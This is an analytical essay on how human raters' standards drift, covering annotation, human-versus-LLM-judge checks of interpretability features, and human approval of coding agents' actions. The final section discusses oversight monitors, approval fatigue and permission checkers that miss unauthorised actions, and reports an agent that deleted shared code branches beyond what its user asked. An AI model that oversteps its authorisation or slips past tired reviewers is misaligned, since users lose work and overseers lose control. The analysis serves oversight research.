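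Hidden repeats would catch the problem. If Ann labelled all 100 tweets early and again late, 74 of her labels would match if she had drifted, compared with about 90 if she hadn't. The direction of the changes is even more informative, because about 22 would go from negative to neutral and only 4 the other way, whereas random slips would produce roughly equal numbers.

The example also shows a weakness in the 48-hour window. If annotators drift together over the weeks, having everyone label the same batch at the same time will raise their agreement without making their labels better.

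### Hateful tweets and annoying phrases

In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) estimated how the chance of a label changes with the number of items a person has already done, rather than how much people agree with each other. People became less likely to call a statement hateful or offensive as the task went on. The effect was statistically significant, though Beck describes it as small.

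Other features of a labelling job can also shift labels considerably. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which annotators judged tweets on two successive screens, one asking about hate speech and the other about offensive language. They marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first, but 39.3% when it came second. A team that reorders the questions halfway through a job could easily mistake the resulting change for drift.

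The decline Beck found is in the same direction as the fall in mammogram readers' recall rate, and a rising threshold could explain both. Annotators might also be getting used to nasty language, or choosing whatever answer takes the least work. Effort does seem to affect labels. In another of Beck's experiments, people checked labels they believed an AI had suggested, and they corrected fewer of them when they had to supply the right value as well as flag the mistake. The tweets have no answer key, so nobody can say whether the early or late labels were better.

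In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used a design that distinguishes more of these possibilities. They studied how often the phrase "rather than" appears in research papers on language technology, and whether it irritates readers. Two of the researchers each labelled 1,000 uses as annoying, legitimate or unsure, without knowing whether a use came from 2019 or 2026. Each saw the uses in a different random order and worked in two batches on different days. In each batch, 40 early items reappeared later under new identifiers.

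A1 gave the same label as before to 61 of the 80 repeats, and A2 did so for 67. Most of the changes were between "legitimate" and "unsure". A1 changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, while A2 changed two to "annoying" and none from it. Neither pattern suggests much drift within a batch.

A1 reported finding the phrase more and more annoying, but marked 11.5% of the 2026 uses as annoying in the first batch and 11.6% in the second. A2 reported no such feeling, but A2's rate rose from 5.6% to 10.0%, with the change appearing between the batches and not within either one. Tiredness should build up during a session and ease overnight, so it's a poor explanation for a change that appeared on a new day. The team had analysed the first batch before anyone labelled the second, which may have made A2 more alert to annoying uses.

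The evidence that A2's standard changed is only suggestive, since a test for a trend across the whole job gave p = 0.07. The repeated items can't confirm the change because they all came from the same batch as the originals. Mixing some first-day items into the second day's work would have tested for it directly.

Repeated items also help explain why people disagree. A1 and A2 seldom found the same uses annoying (κ was 0.18), but each was much more consistent with their own earlier judgements, so most of the disagreement came from taste. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026) applies the same idea to people's preferences about what a robot should do. Its participants saw 20 of 1,800 scenarios again, and the researchers gave more weight to participants whose answers were stable.

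### Which records to keep

| Record | What a team can learn from it | What could mislead the team |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Whether the rate of a label changes with position, since early and late items are alike on average | A change in rate doesn't reveal which labels are right |
| Timestamps | Session lengths, breaks, speed, and the time between two people's labels | Deadlines and practice change along with time |
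| Runs of identical labels | Whether one label influences the next | Runs also grow when one label becomes more common or similar items sit together |
| Hidden repeats | Whether the same person still applies the same rule | People may remember their answer, or may have been wrong both times |

A loose standard for comparing repeated ratings can miss changes in how an annotator labels. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of model responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, but two ratings picked at random from five points would be that close 52% of the time. An annotator who had become one point harsher on every item would also meet this standard. Teams should check the direction of the average change as well as its size,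 to detect this kind of shift.

Rare labels need extra repeats. A1 and A2 each marked fewer than a tenth of the items as annoying, so 80 random repeats would include only about seven that A1 had marked that way and about five that A2 had. Repeating more of the items that an annotator first called annoying creates a false trend. Some of those first labels were slips, and the annotator will seem to have become more lenient when they don't make the same slips again. Choosing items that a different annotator marked as annoying avoids most of this bias.

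### Preference labels

Companies train language models partly on preference labels. A person compares two replies and picks the better one, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices. No published study appears to have measured how people's choices change the longer they work at the task.

Public datasets seldom include the necessary records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that these datasets often include timestamps but usually omit time on task, breaks and workload, and don't reliably identify the raters. Without knowing who gave each label, an outsider can't use timestamps to work out when anyone's session began. Repeated items are also scarce, according to Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active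 Learning*, simulated a system that assigns work according to annotators' mood and fatigue, but assumed that fatigue worsened performance by 2% or 4%.

Available repeat tests show a lot of inconsistency even without a long job. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of replies, then did so again three days later. They preferred the same reply in 68% of 75 comparisons. They repeated their preference 73.9% of the time when they had originally called a reply "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The second figure is not far above chance, and the researchers left the "slightly better" comparisons out when they tested models. Anyone measuring drift in preferences has to distinguish it from this existing inconsistency.

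Ghafouri and colleagues found a rater who scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a friendly reply, at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They think people often have no real opinion about such items and answer because they have to. They argue that inattention can't fully explain the inconsistency, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too. But they sorted the inconsistent ratings largely by the content of the exchange, so some of those ratings could still have come from tired raters.

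Inconsistency may also bias labels in one direction. In a dataset of harmfulness ratings, the less consistent half of the raters gave scores about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Removing the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. If tiredness makes raters inconsistent, it might make them more permissive too. But part of this relationship may come from how consistency is measured, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

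Collecting more labels won't remove a shift that many raters share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write about distress from disturbing material, but their arithmetic applies equally well to tiredness. Suppose raters normally prefer one kind of reply with probability p, and a fraction f of the labels come from raters in an altered state, who prefer it with probability p + δ. The average is p + fδ. If f is 0.20 and δ is 0.15, an even split becomes 53 to 47.

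Training can enlarge that difference. In an idealised model, training multiplies the odds of the system producing the favoured reply by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the system's original behaviour. If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple. All these inputs are assumptions, and nobody has measured f or δ for tired raters.

Teams that publish preference data could start by reporting how agreement between annotators changes over the course of the job. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) describes 5,651 comparisons, each labelled by three experts, with an overall κ of 0.43 and a range by topic from 0.35 for the arts to 0.50 for law. It also treats the 71.4% agreement rate between pairs of experts as a practical ceiling for any model trained on the labels. That makes sense if the experts disagreed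 because the comparisons were ambiguous, but if some experts changed their standards during the job, a better-run job would have a higher ceiling.

### Running the job

Most safeguards have to be in place before labeling starts. A team should assign items to batches at random, give each annotator a different order within the batch, and record a timestamp and an anonymous code for every label. It should also report agreement for each batch, as Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend.

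They also suggest having annotators relabel a few training items at the start of each batch. This takes little time, but annotators may remember the answers they agreed on in training, and they are likely to be freshest at the start of a batch. Hidden repeats of ordinary items from all earlier batches, scattered through the later ones, avoid both problems.

Teams can also check for drift by having one annotator do the batches in reverse order. That annotator's early labels then cover the same items as a colleague's late ones, so drift that the two share shows up as disagreement. In the example with Ann and Ben, agreement on the last batch would drop from 90.5% to 74.3%. The team would have a worse figure to publish, but they would know that something had changed.

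When the labels on repeated items change in a consistent way, the team has to decide which reading of the guidelines it wants and add the disputed cases as worked examples. It then has to relabel the affected items from the last point where the repeats still matched.

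## Rating model features by hand

Researchers often use a few dozen human ratings of a model's features to decide whether a language model should rate thousands of others, so a mistaken rating can do more damage than a mislabelled tweet, which affects only one item in a dataset. If the raters changed their standards as they worked, the language model may apply the changed standard to everything it rates.

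### How researchers test an explanation

A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers begin with a random sample. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) took 128 features from each autoencoder they compared. For each feature, they gathered 15 texts on which it activated, ordered from strongest to weakest, and marked the activating words. One feature activated on "round" in sentences about a bowl and about mosquito bites, and on "circular" in one about the Moon's craters. An explainer, either a person or a language model, reads these texts and describes the feature in a sentence of up to 30 words, which here would be "This feature activates on words for round shapes."

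A judge then reads the explanation and 15 new texts, and predicts which of them activate the feature. Most are easy to judge. A text about a watch-like "circular polished silver bezel" obviously fits, and one about Facebook doesn't. A text that mentions the eleventh round of a sports competition is harder. The instructions are not to interpret the explanation too narrowly, but that doesn't settle whether this text fits. The answer depends on how strict the judge is, and the same person might answer differently in the morning and the afternoon.

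Other researchers ask people directly whether an explanation fits, using a yes-or-no question or a rating scale. This is quicker, but the network doesn't provide correct answers to check the responses against, so researchers can only compare one person's verdict with another's.

People are too slow to rate every feature by either method. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested descriptions of about 12,000 features in four language models. At this scale, researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that does the rating in place of a person. To show that the judge is reliable, they typically have people rate a small sample and report how often the judge agrees with them.

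### Four studies that compared people with an LLM judge

Jin and colleagues recruited three annotators at a university. For each of 30 features, the annotators read the marked texts, wrote their own explanation and predicted which of 15 new texts would activate the feature. They agreed with the LLM judge, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, on about 97.3% of the 1,350 predictions. Agreement on feature scores was weaker. A feature's score is the share of its predictions that are correct, and the correlation between human and LLM scores averaged 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across annotators. Most features probably scored so high that there was little variation to correlate. Still, agreement on single predictions doesn't mean that people and the judge would rank features in the same order.

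Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each word to only a few of them. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to explain which words go to which expert. Two people then independently labelled 150 passages, six for each of 25 experts, according to whether the highlighted words matched the explanation. They agreed with each other on 80.7% of the passages (κ = 0.49) and with an LLM judge on 85.7% (κ = 0.60). Lasy and colleagues attributed some of the disagreement to people's different thresholds in borderline cases.

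*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how the text that activates a feature relates to the text the feature makes the model write. For example, a feature might activate on "kitten" and make the model more likely to write "cute". Two of the paper's authors rated 40 of these explanations from 1 to 5, without seeing each other's ratings or the LLM judge's. With 4 as the pass mark, the judge agreed with one of them on 38 explanations and with the other on 37. Because the sample is small, even 38 out of 40 is compatible with a true agreement rate as low as 83%.

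Liu and colleagues also had a second LLM judge score 250 features, and it agreed with the first on 80.4% of pass decisions. The two models agreed less often than a model and a person had on the 40 features, possibly because the samples differed. The 40 features were chosen to include low, middle and high scores, while the 250 had an average score of 4.0, exactly the pass mark. A slight difference in standards changes many more verdicts when scores are near that mark. Agreement on a sample with many clear cases may therefore be a poor guide to agreement on the features the judge will rate.

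*Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026) describes how Zhang, Wang and Su looked for features that control personality traits in a model's writing. They turned each candidate feature up and down, and judges read the resulting text to decide whether, for example, the model had become clearly more or less extraverted. Three psychologists judged 723 candidates independently, discussed their disagreements and accepted 138. An LLM judge accepted 286, although its instructions were to reject a feature if unsure. The two lists shared 103 features, or 74.6% of the psychologists' list.

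That percentage is a hit rate, if one takes the psychologists' verdicts as correct. The false-alarm rate was 31%, because the judge also accepted 183 of the 585 candidates that the psychologists had rejected. Those 183 made up nearly two-thirds of the features on the judge's list. The judge and the psychologists agreed on 505 candidates, or 70%, while a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with them on 81%. These counts give a κ of only 0.31.

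| | People's ratings | Agreement between people | Agreement with the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | 3 people, 450 predictions each | Not reported | 97.3% |
| Lasy and colleagues | 2 people, 150 passages | 80.7% | 85.7% |
| Liu and colleagues | 2 people, 40 features | 92.5% | 95.0% and 92.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 people, 723 features | κ of 0.74 before discussion | 70% |

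The four teams' descriptions of their human ratings don't state the order in which people saw the features, how long they worked at a stretch, whether they took breaks or whether they rated anything twice. Jin and colleagues do specify a random order, but it applies to the 15 texts that the LLM judge sees for each feature, not to the features themselves or to the human annotators' work.

These omissions probably matter little for 40 features, which a person could rate in an hour or two. They could matter more for the 723 candidates, which would take about six hours at 30 seconds each. Zhang and colleagues' examples show five pieces of text per candidate. The psychologists' initial agreement ranged from a κ of 0.63 for features linked to conscientiousness to 0.87 for agreeableness. If they rated one trait at a time, some of this difference could come from when they rated each trait, but if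 they saw the traits in a random order, it probably reflects how hard each trait is to judge.

### An 11-point gap between two equal methods

Suppose that a team wants to know which of two methods, A or B, writes better explanations. Each method has explained 400 features, and in each case 60% of the explanations, or 240, truly fit. One person rates all of A's explanations in the morning and all of B's in the afternoon. (The figures in this example are invented.)

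In the morning, the rater checks method A and accepts 90% of the 240 explanations that fit and 20% of the 160 that don't. A scores 62%, with 216 + 32 = 248 acceptances out of 400. By the afternoon, the rater has become more lenient and accepts 95% of method B's 240 explanations that fit and 40% of the 160 that don't. B scores 73%, with 228 + 64 = 292 acceptances. The team concludes that B is 11 points better, although the two methods are equally good.

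A significance test won't help because it can't rule out an effect of rating order. It would show only that a gap this large had about a one in a thousand chance of arising from which features the team happened to sample. Rating more features in the same order would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

If the team knows the rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate at each stage, it can correct the scores. The observed share of acceptances is made up of hits and false alarms:

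observed = (true share × H) + (1 − true share) × F

Rearranging this gives

true share = (observed − F) / (H − F)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The table applies it to the morning rater and to three ways the rater might have changed by the afternoon.

| Rater | H | F | Observed share | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 0.90 | 0.20 | 62% | (0.62 − 0.20) / 0.70 = 60% |
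| Afternoon, more lenient | 0.95 | 0.40 | 73% | (0.73 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 60% |
| Afternoon, stricter | 0.80 | 0.10 | 52% | (0.52 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 60% |
| Afternoon, less discriminating | 0.80 | 0.35 | 62% | (0.62 − 0.35) / 0.45 = 60% |

With the stricter rater, method A wins by 10 points instead of losing by 11. No study has established whether people become stricter or more lenient as they rate features, and evidence from other tasks is mixed. Mammogram readers recalled fewer women as a session went on, and annotators marked fewer tweets as hateful, so feature raters might also accept fewer explanations. But people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code approved more of it over time, and a feature rater who wants to finish might start accepting anything plausible. A team therefore can't correct for the shift by assuming its direction.

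The decline in the last row is harder to notice. The rater accepts 62% of explanations in both the morning and the afternoon, so a supervisor who tracked the acceptance rate would see nothing wrong, even though d′ has fallen from 2.12 to 1.23. The decline makes real differences between methods look smaller, because the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by H − F. If one method were truly 10 points better than another, the morning rater would show a gap of 7 points, and this afternoon rater a gap of 4.5.

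### Why shuffling is better than correcting

The correction depends on accurate estimates of H and F, which take many ratings to obtain. Suppose the team measures them in the morning and again in the afternoon, each time with 40 explanations that it knows are right and 40 that it knows are wrong. The corrected gap between A and B would be zero on average, as it should be, but its margin of error would be about 20 points in either direction. That is nearly twice the false gap the team wanted to remove.

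The planted explanations also have to be as difficult as the real ones. Borrowing an explanation from another feature is an easy way to create one that doesn't fit, but a rater will spot most of these mismatches at a glance. Suppose the lenient afternoon rater accepts 10% of such obvious mismatches and 40% of the subtler ones in the actual work. The team would then put 0.10 into the formula instead of 0.40 and wrongly adjust method B's score from 73% to 74%.

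The same H and F may also not apply to both methods. Lasy and colleagues' explanations can be long, since an expert may handle several unrelated kinds of text. One explanation covers injuries such as bruises, programming and scientific notation, the endings of brand names, and electronic components. A rater has more chances to find a match in an explanation like this than in a single sentence about round shapes, so false alarms could be more common. Comparing the two types of explanation would require separate planted items for each.

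Shuffling the explanations from both methods together takes no extra work and avoids most of this problem, because each method then gets a similar mix of morning and afternoon ratings. With the rater who becomes more lenient, both would score about 67.5%, which is too high, but the comparison between them is fair. Raters also shouldn't know which method wrote each explanation. The correction is still useful when a team needs the actual share of good explanations and not just a ranking.

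### How an LLM judge can inherit a late rater's standards

A team can pass errors in human ratings on to a judge by adjusting the judge until it agrees with people, even without training it on those ratings. Many LLM judges give a graded score, so someone has to decide which scores count as acceptance. Lasy and colleagues' judge scores each passage from 0 to 4, and they counted 2 or more as a match to include plausible but incomplete matches. A team could instead choose the cut-off that best reproduces its human ratings.

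Suppose a team does this with the 400 explanations from method B. With a cut-off of 3, the judge accepts the same explanations the morning rater would. With a cut-off of 2, it also accepts the 44 that only the lenient afternoon rater would accept. Of those 44, 12 fit and 32 don't.

| Cut-off | Accepted | Correct verdicts | Agreement with morning standards | Agreement with afternoon ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
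| 3 or more | 248 | 344 of 400 (86%) | 100% | 89% |
| 2 or more | 292 | 324 of 400 (81%) | 89% | 100% |

If the team has only the afternoon ratings, it will choose a cut-off of 2 and report perfect agreement with a human expert, even though the other cut-off would have given more correct verdicts. The judge will then apply the afternoon standard to every feature it rates. A third method, with explanations that fit only 30% of the time, would score 56.5% instead of the 41% it would score under the morning standard.

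Cut-offs make a large difference in real studies too. Liu and colleagues count an interpretation of a feature as successful only if it passes several tests, including a score of at least 4 out of 5 from an LLM judge for the connection between the feature's inputs and outputs. By this standard, 80.0% of their 250 features succeeded. If the judge had scored every feature one point lower, only 16.4% would have succeeded. If it had scored every feature one point higher, the figure would have stayed at 80.0%, because the features that newly reached the cut-off would still have failed another test.

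In another example, Lasy and colleagues tested a different team's explanation method on one model and got an average F1 score of only 0.38, although that team had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts. F1 combines the share of positive texts that the judge finds with the share of its positive verdicts that are right. The other team's judge accepted a rough match, while the one Lasy and colleagues used required a specific match. Only 15% of Lasy and colleagues' texts were positive, compared with half of the other team's, and this difference alone would lower the score. They rightly say that the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

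Human standards can also enter a study without a panel of raters. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) uses an automatic rule to decide whether a feature has a clear meaning. The rule checks whether the words most closely tied to the feature resemble one another and whether a few of them dominate. An LLM judge agreed closely with the rule, with an average κ of 0.83. However, Liu and Deng set the rule's cut-offs after inspecting features by hand, so its standard is partly their own.

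In one model, an average of 24% of features per layer met the rule's criteria for a clear meaning. This rose to 50% with the loosest cut-offs that Liu and Deng tried and fell to 10% with the strictest. The pattern of differences between early and late layers stayed much the same across the cut-offs. A lenient or strict inspector would therefore have changed the percentage without much weakening their main argument, which concerns that pattern. The κ of 0.83 is also somewhat inflated, because the judge saw only features that passed all three parts of the rule or failed all three, and not those that passed one or two, which are presumably the hardest to judge.

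### Judges that don't get tired

One might argue that these problems are a reason to stop using human raters. A language model with fixed instructions applies the same standard to every feature, regardless of when it rates each method. This consistency matters when methods differ only slightly. Jin and colleagues' autoencoder scored 0.924 for how well an LLM judge could predict its features, and a close rival scored 0.921. They claim only that their method does not harm interpretability, but a human rater whose standards shifted by one percentage point could have made either method look clearly better.

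An LLM judge is also easy to replace with another. Jin and colleagues repeated their scoring with GPT-5, a larger model from the same company, and its scores correlated with the original judge's at 0.81 to 0.94, depending on the method. But agreement between language models shows only that they have similar standards, which may both be too lenient. To show that a judge's standard is right, researchers compare its scores with those of human raters, who may have been rating for hours.

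Lasy and colleagues' results could support a stronger reply, that the judge is more accurate than the people. People agreed with each other 80.7% of the time and with the judge 85.7% of the time. If everyone's errors were independent and equally likely in both directions, these rates would mean that each person was wrong about 11% of the time and the judge only about 4%. This may be true, but the difference between the two agreement rates was not statistically significant, and the errors may not be independent, since a vague explanation could mislead a person and a language model in the same way.

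Another problem with testing whether a judge agrees with people as well as they agree with each other is that the test gets easier as the people become less accurate. Two raters who each make independent errors on 5% of items agree 90.5% of the time, but if tiredness raises their error rate to 11%, they agree only about 80% of the time. A judge that falls short of the fresh raters' level of agreement might match the tired raters' level. A team should therefore check that agreement between people is high before treating a judge's equal score as a good result.

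Some teams keep a person in the process. Zhang and colleagues have a psychologist audit the LLM judge's labels, and three psychologists settle the uncertain cases. This is sensible given the judge's 183 false alarms, but it brings back all the questions about review order and breaks. It may also change the psychologist's standards, because people tend to report targets more readily when targets are more common. If the audit concentrates on features the judge has accepted, about 36% of them would be good by the earlier panel's verdicts, compared with 19% of the original candidates.

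A better way to avoid drifting standards is to check annotators' answers against the network itself wherever possible. Jin and colleagues could compare their annotators' predictions with each feature's real activations and calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates for the first and last features each person saw. This would take no extra rating, as long as someone recorded the order in which the features were shown. It would also show whether the annotator or the LLM judge was wrong when they disagreed.

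Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a language model read a description of a feature and write five sentences that should activate it and five that shouldn't. They run the sentences through the network, and the description passes if the first five produce higher activations on average. Nobody has to judge whether the description fits, but a loose description may pass, and the result depends on how well the language model writes the sentences.

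To test what a feature does to the model's output, Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an LLM judge three sets of text. The model wrote one set while they boosted that feature, and the other two while they boosted random features. The judge has to pick the set that matches the feature's description. Because the choice is forced, leniency can't raise the judge's score, and guessing would succeed a third of the time.

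These tests can't entirely replace human ratings, because researchers who claim that people can understand a feature must at some point check this with people. An explanation might let a language model make excellent predictions but be too long or obscure for a person to use, and some features may respond to patterns that no person would recognise.

When they do, the ratings they use to check a judge should come from every part of the session and from an ordinary sample of features, including borderline ones. The judge's hit rate and false-alarm rate are more useful than its overall agreement, as the comparison with the psychologists shows. If the judge seems to agree more with ratings from one half of the session than the other, the team should find out why before choosing a cut-off.

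### Who decides whether a neuron has one job?

Researchers build sparse autoencoders largely because they believe that a network's individual neurons mix unrelated concepts. A team could test this belief by having a judge read the texts that activate each neuron and decide whether the neuron has one main job. Suppose that the judge finds one main job in 90% of neurons. (This figure and the error rates below are invented.)

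The result depends on what counts as one job. A neuron that responds to "bruise", "blister" and "stunned" might have one job, detecting injuries, or two or three. To interpret a figure like 90%, a reader needs to know whether a person or a language model counted the jobs, and how often that judge would mistake a neuron with several jobs for one with a single job.

Under the correction formula, if a judge recognises 95% of the neurons with one job but also wrongly counts 40% of those with several as having one, an observed share of 90% corresponds to a true share of about 91%. A judge as lenient as the afternoon rater would barely distort the result here. But if the judge wrongly counts 80% of the neurons with several jobs, the true share is only 67%. A language model might be that lenient if it is told to sum up each neuron in a single sentence, since a vague enough sentence can cover almost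 anything.

Researchers could measure this leniency by mixing the activating texts of two unrelated neurons and presenting them to the judge as if they came from one. The judge's false-alarm rate is the share of these mixtures in which it finds a single theme. If people do the judging, spreading the mixtures through the session would also show whether they become more willing to see a single theme over time.

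## Approving the actions of AI agents

A team that doubts its ratings of model features can redo them, but a command approved for an agent may delete files before anyone reconsiders. Agents also ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the common name for this, approval fatigue. Habit and the rarity of dangerous commands can have the same effect, although the name suggests tiredness.

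### One dangerous command per session

The testers in Anthropic's experiment, published in August 2026, were professionals working in an environment built for a coding study, not on their own code. They knew it was an evaluation, but not which behaviour mattered. Approving the planted command did no damage.

Testers refused 143 of the 1,053 planted commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, a setting in which a language model instead of the user checks each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

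The fall in refusals, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, explains little of the failure. If every tester had kept refusing at the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands and still missed 83%. Breaks that restored everyone to that rate would therefore have prevented only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%. The decline would matter more in longer sessions, because someone who answers 300 prompts in a day would answer most of them at the lower rate.

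Each tester saw a single dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people, and it isn't certain that any individual tester got worse. Anthropic doesn't say that it chose the command's position at random, and the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have clicked fastest from the start.

The low early rate needs explaining more than the decline does. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and dangerous commands were rare, which makes people more likely to approve one. Developers guarding their own work might do better. They approve 97% of prompts in ordinary use, but most prompts are harmless, so this figure doesn't show how well they catch dangerous ones.

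Anthropic was also arguing for a product change, since it published the experiment in its announcement that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. The announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocked in the same sessions, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, so indiscriminate blocking probably doesn't explain the result.

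Evidence from real use shows the same pattern, but it is weaker. Among sessions that the company's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups of sessions may have differed in other ways.

In the experiment, having a person review the commands that auto mode let through would have added very little. Testers refused only 6 of those 116 commands, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. They refused 137 of the 937 commands that auto mode caught, and at that rate they would have refused about 17 of the 116, so the commands that auto mode missed seem to have been hard for people to catch too.

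### Actions that go further than the user asked

Clearly dangerous commands are the easiest to catch, but agents also do harm by exceeding their instructions. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a project's code, and the agent started deleting the shared copies on the server. The user may have wanted to delete only the copies on their own computer.

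Auto mode missed 17% of 52 overeager actions from real sessions. The sample is so small that the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The sample may also be too easy, because it contains only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards.

Product checkers did much worse in *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026). Claude Code's checker missed 67% of 24 unauthorised actions, Qwen Code's missed 80% of 35, and OpenAI Codex's missed 92% of 84. When the researchers explicitly stated the authorised scope in the same requests, misses fell to 8% for Claude Code, 20% for Qwen Code and 20–26% for Codex. False blocks also fell, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code.

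Anthropic examined auto mode's misses and found that the checker had usually identified the deletion or overwriting as dangerous but had wrongly treated something the user said as permission for it. A request to "clean up" a piece of work, for example, doesn't authorise erasing its history. Only the user knows for certain what they meant to allow, and an explicit statement of scope gives the checker that information.

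The 13.6% figure understates how well people can judge such cases. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a trip budget. The 34 participants who ruled on every action separately stopped 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones. Their job was much easier than that of Anthropic's testers because they saw few prompts, the descriptions were in plain English, and 39% of the actions were overreaching.

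### Habit or earned trust among code reviewers

Approval rates also change over months. Among the 400 code reviewers studied by Yu and colleagues, approval of agents' work rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. The reviewers did a median of only 17 reviews each, spread over up to seven months, so fatigue within a session is unlikely to be the cause. The study used human-written code from the same projects as a control. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' submissions and 37.8% of people's. By June, their approval rate was about 10 percentage points higher for agents' code than for people's.

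Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation, mainly because written comments fell by 22% while approvals rose. They argue that reviewers who had simply come to trust the agents would have approved more but inspected just as closely.

That argument is weaker than it looks, because comments reflect how many faults a reviewer finds as well as how hard they look. In the first tenth of their reviews, people approved 27.9% of submissions and left an average of 1.01 comments. In the last tenth, they approved 42.4% and left 0.79. If approvals never came with comments and the remaining reviews averaged 1.40 throughout, the rise in approvals alone would lower the average to 0.81, accounting for nearly the whole fall. Some approvals surely come with comments, so this is an upper limit on the effect of approvals. Still, better code would produce more approvals and fewer comments without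 anyone becoming careless.

Yu and colleagues answer the suggestion that the code improved with two findings. The typical submission didn't get smaller, and approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date, although all four main agents received updates during the year. But size is a weak measure of quality. Each reviewer also gained experience as the year went on, so the effects of experience and date are hard to separate with so few reviews per person. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent.

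The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Most of this is waiting time, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent reading. If their backlogs were growing, work pressure rather than habit or trust could explain some of the approvals.

The evidence doesn't show which of these accounts is right. An approval rate of 36.8% is far too low to suggest rubber-stamping, and it is sensible for a reviewer to relax when an agent's work has been reliable. A project could learn more by using its own bug reports to check whether code approved in a reviewer's later reviews needed more repairs than code approved in their first ones.

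### A reviewer with a limited capacity

If each approval uses up attention, asking a person to check more actions could make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled this for a guard, a program that gives each action a risk score and sends the riskier ones to a person. Sending an action to a person is called escalation. Everything else runs without review. On the l-th review, the person catches a dangerous action with probability

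r(l) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, l − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review and then loses two percentage points with each further one. Reliability is 0.5 at the 50th review and reaches its floor of 0.2 at the 65th. The formula has no term for rest.

In a simulation with 125 actions and this capacity, the best policy escalated 64% of the actions and let through 42% of the dangerous ones. Escalating every action let through 57% of the dangerous ones.

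An optimum below full escalation follows almost directly from the formula. The number of dangerous actions caught is the number of them escalated multiplied by the reviewer's average reliability over the session. A guard that ranks actions well escalates the dangerous ones first, so the last actions it adds are nearly all harmless. They barely increase the number of dangerous actions escalated, but reviewing them keeps lowering the average reliability.

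The guard's ranking matters as much as the reviewer's fatigue. If the guard ranked actions no better than chance, escalating more actions would always catch more bad ones, because even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches a fifth of the bad actions they see.

Turan says that the result comes from an assumption about fatigue, not from observing people, and concedes that assuming a perfect fresh reviewer is optimistic. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, less than the reviewer in Turan's model catches when completely worn out.

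The table compares the two reviewers on an invented day of 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, which arrive in random order. The second reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions up to the 25th prompt. That rate then falls steadily to 5% at the 50th prompt and stays there.

| Actions escalated | Dangerous ones among them | Caught by the model's reviewer (C = 25) | Caught by a reviewer like Anthropic's testers |
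|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8 | 8.0 | 1.4 |
| 50 | 9 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.6 | 0.9 |

Both reviewers do better with fewer escalations, so the qualitative conclusion still holds. But with realistic reviewers, choosing the best number of escalations stops only half a dangerous action more out of ten. Blocking the 25 riskiest actions outright would stop eight of the ten, but would also block 17 harmless ones. Tuning the number of prompts is worthwhile, but improving what happens at each prompt should come first.

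The 64% figure is not a reliable estimate for ordinary work either. Turan deliberately chose difficult actions and labelled two-thirds of them as needing approval or blocking, whereas dangerous actions are rare in ordinary work. The labels are also disputable. When a language model simulated three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, they agreed only moderately about the same actions (κ = 0.52).

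### Where people still push back

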